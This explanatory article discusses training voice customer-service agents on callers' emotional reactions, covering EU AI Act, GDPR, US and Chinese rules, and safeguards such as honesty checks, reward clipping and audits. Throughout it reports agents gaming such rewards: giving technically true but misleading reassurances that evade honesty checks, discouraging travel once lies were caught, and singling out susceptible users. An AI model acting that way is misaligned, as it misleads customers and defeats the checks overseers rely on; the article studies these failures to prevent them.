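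Among people who were dependent on ChatGPT at the start, the engaging voice led to less dependence by the end than text did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that warmth makes people dependent.

Rewards based on emotion can also teach useful skills. *RLVER* (2025) trained a medium-sized text model using simulated users' emotion scores as the reward. The model matched leading commercial models on a test of emotional support and kept most of its general reasoning ability. Real people may not react as the simulated users did, but this is decent evidence that such a reward doesn't have to produce empty flattery.

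In the jigsaw example, the agent could also refuse more kindly. It could say that it's sorry, that the return period ended last week, and that she could try selling the jigsaw second-hand. Suppose she then sounds only slightly disappointed, at −0.1, and there is a 20% chance that she interrupts. This reply earns −0.3, compared with −0.7 for the blunt refusal, so the kinder of the two honest replies correctly gets the higher reward. The problem arises when the same reward is used to choose between honest and misleading replies.

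A developer could therefore check each reply against the shop's records and give any misleading one a score of −1, whatever the customer's reaction. If the check misses a share $m$ of the empty reassurances, they earn an average of

$$0.45\,m-(1-m)=1.45\,m-1$$

This is lower than the kind refusal's −0.3 as long as $m$ is below about 48%, so training would still favour honesty even if the check missed nearly half of the empty reassurances.

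That calculation assumes that the misses are random, but they might not be. When a filter caught its lies, Williams and colleagues' booking agent learned to discourage people from travelling. The jigsaw agent might likewise learn to say, "I've passed this on to the returns team." If that statement is true, it will pass the check every time, even if the team always says no.

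## Which laws and safeguards limit these rewards?

An agent that tells the jigsaw customer "I've passed this on to the returns team" probably breaks no law. Most rules that affect vocal rewards limit how companies may record voices and infer emotions from them, and few cover what an agent learns as a result. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules.

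### When does a reward count as emotion recognition?

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count characteristics of someone's voice as biometric data, even if nobody could use them to identify the speaker. Under the guidelines, emotions include satisfaction and amusement, and a company can't avoid the rules by saying that its software only detects an angry attitude. The definition therefore covers a classifier that estimates from pitch whether a caller is satisfied, but not software that makes the same estimate from a transcript.

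Under the guidelines, concluding that a speaker is angry counts as emotion recognition, but detecting a raised voice does not. A developer who deducts a point for every sigh seems to have a weak case for arguing that the software only detects a sound, because the deduction assumes that a sigh means dissatisfaction.

The law is less clear on interruptions. Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, distinguishes tools that count silences and interruptions from tools that infer anger or stress from the voice. On that view, a developer could probably count corrections such as "No, four" without running an emotion recognition system. Scoring impatience from someone's speaking rhythm would be riskier. A speech model that learns directly from callers' audio and never labels an emotion is even harder to classify, because the definition of an emotion recognition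 system depends on the system's purpose.

### Employees and customers

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission gives the example of a call centre, which may not track its employees' anger through their voices. The ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger, for instance to help employees cope with difficult callers.

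Many recordings contain both customers and employees. If the shop's agent passes an upset customer to a human colleague and the emotion classifier keeps running on both sides of the call, the shop is now monitoring an employee. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training, but only if the results don't reach the human resources department and can't affect assessments or promotion.

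A speech agent that serves a company's own staff has a bigger problem, because the ban appears to cover any reward that depends on inferring an employee's emotions, even if the employer only wants to improve the agent. An example is a reward based on how annoyed a nurse sounds when she phones her hospital's IT help desk. The ban also covers job interviews. A language-learning app may infer emotions from a learner's voice if she chose the app herself, but not if her school requires her to use it.

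### What applies in December 2026?

An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of the Act's duties but not the ones that matter most here:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
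| High-risk duties for permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking the quality of training data and arranging human oversight. Most systems already on the market when these duties begin will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest that an AI companion could count as high-risk if its developer intends it to infer emotions from users' voices.

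The duty to tell people falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), people must receive a clear notice no later than their first exposure to the system, whether it analyses them live or afterwards. A shop that decides in December to score the emotions in recordings of September calls would therefore apparently have to tell those callers first. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that a spoken notice is acceptable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

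The notice need not give a reason, so a company could comply by saying that it uses emotion recognition, without mentioning that a caller's sigh may help to train the agent. But the European Commission (2026) adds that a notice doesn't make the use lawful, and that data protection law may require more information.

A notice might also change what the developer measures. Callers who know that software is used to detect anger may hide their anger, or exaggerate it to try to reach a human sooner.

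### The ban on manipulation

The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the person is likely to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and to suffer significant harm or cause it to someone else. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its aims, so a developer can't escape them simply by saying that nobody intended the harm. Lawyers could still argue about whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if an agent discovered it by chance during training.

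The jigsaw customer would have trouble using this law, because losing some time and a refund probably isn't significant harm. Consumer protection law seems a better fit, since the agent misled her about what the shop would do. The lonely man who phones for company would have a stronger case if the agent used his loneliness to sell him things he couldn't afford. He would still need evidence of this, and each call might look like ordinary friendliness.

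### What has the caller agreed to?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable caller is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis for each use. Consent can be that basis, but it must be specific and freely given, which is doubtful if the customer has to accept tone analysis to exchange a jigsaw. A familiar message such as "calls may be recorded for training purposes" is also a poor basis for reinforcement learning, because most people would take it to mean training staff.

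A customer can withdraw her consent. The company can then delete her recording, but it can't easily remove the recording's influence from a model already trained on it.

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. The European Commission notes that, under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A rough pitch measurement may therefore count as biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. If a developer recognises returning callers by their voices in order to apply per-speaker baselines, it is using biometric data to identify them, which the GDPR generally prohibits without explicit consent or another specific exception. Recognising callers by account number avoids this restriction.

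Fisher describes American rules as fragmented. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint. A baseline that identifies callers by voice could involve a voiceprint, though an ordinary recording doesn't necessarily. California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it, but that consent doesn't necessarily cover emotion analysis.

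### Rules for AI companions

Recent American laws address emotional dependence more directly, but they mostly regulate AI companions rather than customer service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human.

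California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements for suicidal users and requires break reminders for users known to be children. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. Lawmakers removed a provision from the bill that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion bots from encouraging more use. That provision would have applied much more directly to a reward for keeping people talking.

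China's internet regulator took a different approach in draft rules for human-like AI published in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It would also require separate consent before a provider trains on users' conversations. Yet it would have providers assess users' emotions and dependence so that they can step in when someone is in trouble. EU law treats emotion recognition mainly as a risk, whereas the Chinese draft also treats it as a safeguard. Both approaches have some merit, given that the neutral voice in the ChatGPT trial sometimes failed to detect that people were upset.

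### What technical safeguards prevent

Laws like these leave the choice of reward largely to the developer. The simplest precaution is to use vocal reactions only to find faults, not to train the agent, so that it can't learn to suppress callers' sighs. However, if a manager judges the agent's designers by the number of flagged calls, they may suppress the sighs themselves by rewriting the script to postpone bad news, which is the same fault that the reward would have produced.

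If a developer does want to train on tone, words can help to confirm it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad. (These numbers are invented.) A classifier hears annoyance after 60% of the bad replies and 20% of the good ones, and callers verbally correct the agent after 50% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. If tone and words are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Evidence required | Bad replies caught | Good replies wrongly penalised |
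|---|---:|---:|
| Annoyed tone | 60 | 180 |
| Spoken correction | 50 | 18 |
| Both | 30 | about 4 |

Requiring both an annoyed tone and a correction removes nearly all the false alarms. It also discards 20 genuine corrections from callers who stayed calm, so the agent would learn less from polite people. It would still miss callers who believe a false reassurance, since they have no reason to sound annoyed or correct anything.

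A developer can also limit how much a caller's reaction adds to the reward:

$$R=T+\mathrm{clip}(a,-c,c)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, $a$ is the vocal score, and the clip keeps that score between $-c$ and $c$. With $c=0.1$, an agent can't gain by turning a certain success into a certain failure, but it could gain by accepting a chance of success up to 20 percentage points lower if callers went from sounding very upset to very pleased.

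The limit does even less when both replies lead to the same outcome, as in the refund example, where the customer gets no money either way. With the earlier drift penalty of 0.2, the limit would hold the empty reassurance to 23% of replies instead of 97%. With a penalty of 0.05, the empty reassurance would still reach 86%. The developer therefore needs a separate check for honesty as well as the limit. If the rewards are standardised, the developer also has to apply the limit afterwards, because standardising could otherwise magnify the vocal score again.

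### Keeping some evidence out of training

Some evidence should never enter the reward, so the developer can use it to check the trained agent. Explicit ratings are useful for this, but OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update shows people may like a faulty model at first. Delayed outcomes, such as whether a customer received her refund or had to phone again, are harder to improve with a soothing voice. Fisher likewise recommends measuring complaints and whether the first contact solved the problem.

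Even a measure kept out of training can mislead if developers use it to choose between versions of an agent. If a developer compares 20 equally good versions on the same measure and picks the highest scorer, that version's measured score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above its true score by luck alone. The developer should therefore retest the chosen version with new callers.

Comparing these outcomes between groups of callers may require sensitive data, such as a caller's ethnic origin or whether she has a stutter. The European Union's 2026 amendment extends an exception so that more companies can use such data to detect bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

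Group averages could still miss an agent that singles out a few susceptible callers, because those callers may not share an accent or age. Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out users in this way. If an agent mistreats 2% of callers, a reviewer who reads 50 random calls has a 36% chance of seeing none of the mistreated callers.

### Auditing what the agent tells people

Auditors can test for such behaviour directly. Human testers could phone the agent with the same request, sounding cheerful in one call and lonely or angry in another. The agent may reasonably change its manner, but it should tell every caller about the ten-day delivery or the expired return period. In other tests, the caller could choose an expensive phone tariff to see whether the agent flatters them.

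An auditor who only checks whether each statement is true would miss a misleading one such as "I've passed this on to the returns team." The auditor should therefore also ask each tester after the call what they expect to happen next. If most testers expect a refund that the shop will never pay, the agent has misled them, even if each of its sentences was accurate.

Such an audit is fairly cheap and doesn't need emotion recognition. But testers follow scripts, so the audit may miss opportunities that real callers would give the agent.

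### Interruptions fall, repeat calls rise

Suppose a shop trains its agent with a penalty for interruptions. Afterwards, callers interrupt 12% of replies instead of 20%, but 15% of them phone again about the same problem within two weeks, up from 12%. (These numbers are also invented.)

The agent may have learned to keep callers quiet without helping them, perhaps by postponing bad news or running its sentences together. The developer could check the transcripts and recordings for both.

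But the pattern doesn't prove it. The new agent may have arrived in December, when more parcels go missing. Better echo cancellation could have reduced false barge-ins. And if the shop's warehouse got slower, customers might phone again no matter how well the agent explained the delay.

To find out, the shop should randomly assign customers to three versions over the same weeks: the old agent, the new one, and a third trained in the same way but without the interruption penalty. Each customer should get the same version every time, because a second call is the outcome of interest. The results would point to different causes:

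| Repeat calls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher only with the interruption penalty | The penalty |
| Higher with both newly trained agents | Something else in the training |
| Similar with all three | The season, the warehouse or another outside change |

Each version needs about 2,000 customers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 15%. That is far fewer than the earlier survey experiment needed, partly because the difference is larger and partly because the shop can count repeat calls from people who would never answer a survey. Counting repeat calls will still miss customers who give up and buy their next jigsaw elsewhere, so the shop should also check whether it solved each problem.

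### Deleting the voice

Privacy measures can make some of this checking harder. Wu and colleagues asked people not to share personal information with Moshi, and discarded their audio after transcribing it. Deleting the audio protects users from later attempts to identify them by voice or infer their emotions, but it doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because the transcript can still contain a name or an address.

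It also permanently removes the users' tone, so nobody can check later whether a sigh predicted a bad rating. It is also impossible to run a better speech recogniser on those conversations to find out whether the user said "bean" or "beef", or whether Moshi misheard people with certain accents more often.

A developer could measure pitch and loudness on the caller's phone and send only the results. This would keep the recording private, but nobody could check whether a loud noise was a shout or a passing lorry. If the developer used the measurements to infer emotion, the EU's rules on emotion recognition would still apply.

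Another compromise is to keep audio for a short time from callers who agree to it, though these callers may not be typical. If 30% of 900 contented callers agree but only 10% of 100 angry ones do, angry callers will make up 3.6% of the recordings instead of 10%. Such a sample could still help engineers study mishearings, but it would give a poor estimate of how often callers are angry.

The repeat-call experiment needs no audio. A shop that deletes every recording can still find out whether its agent is solving callers' problems, as long as it logs who phoned and why.
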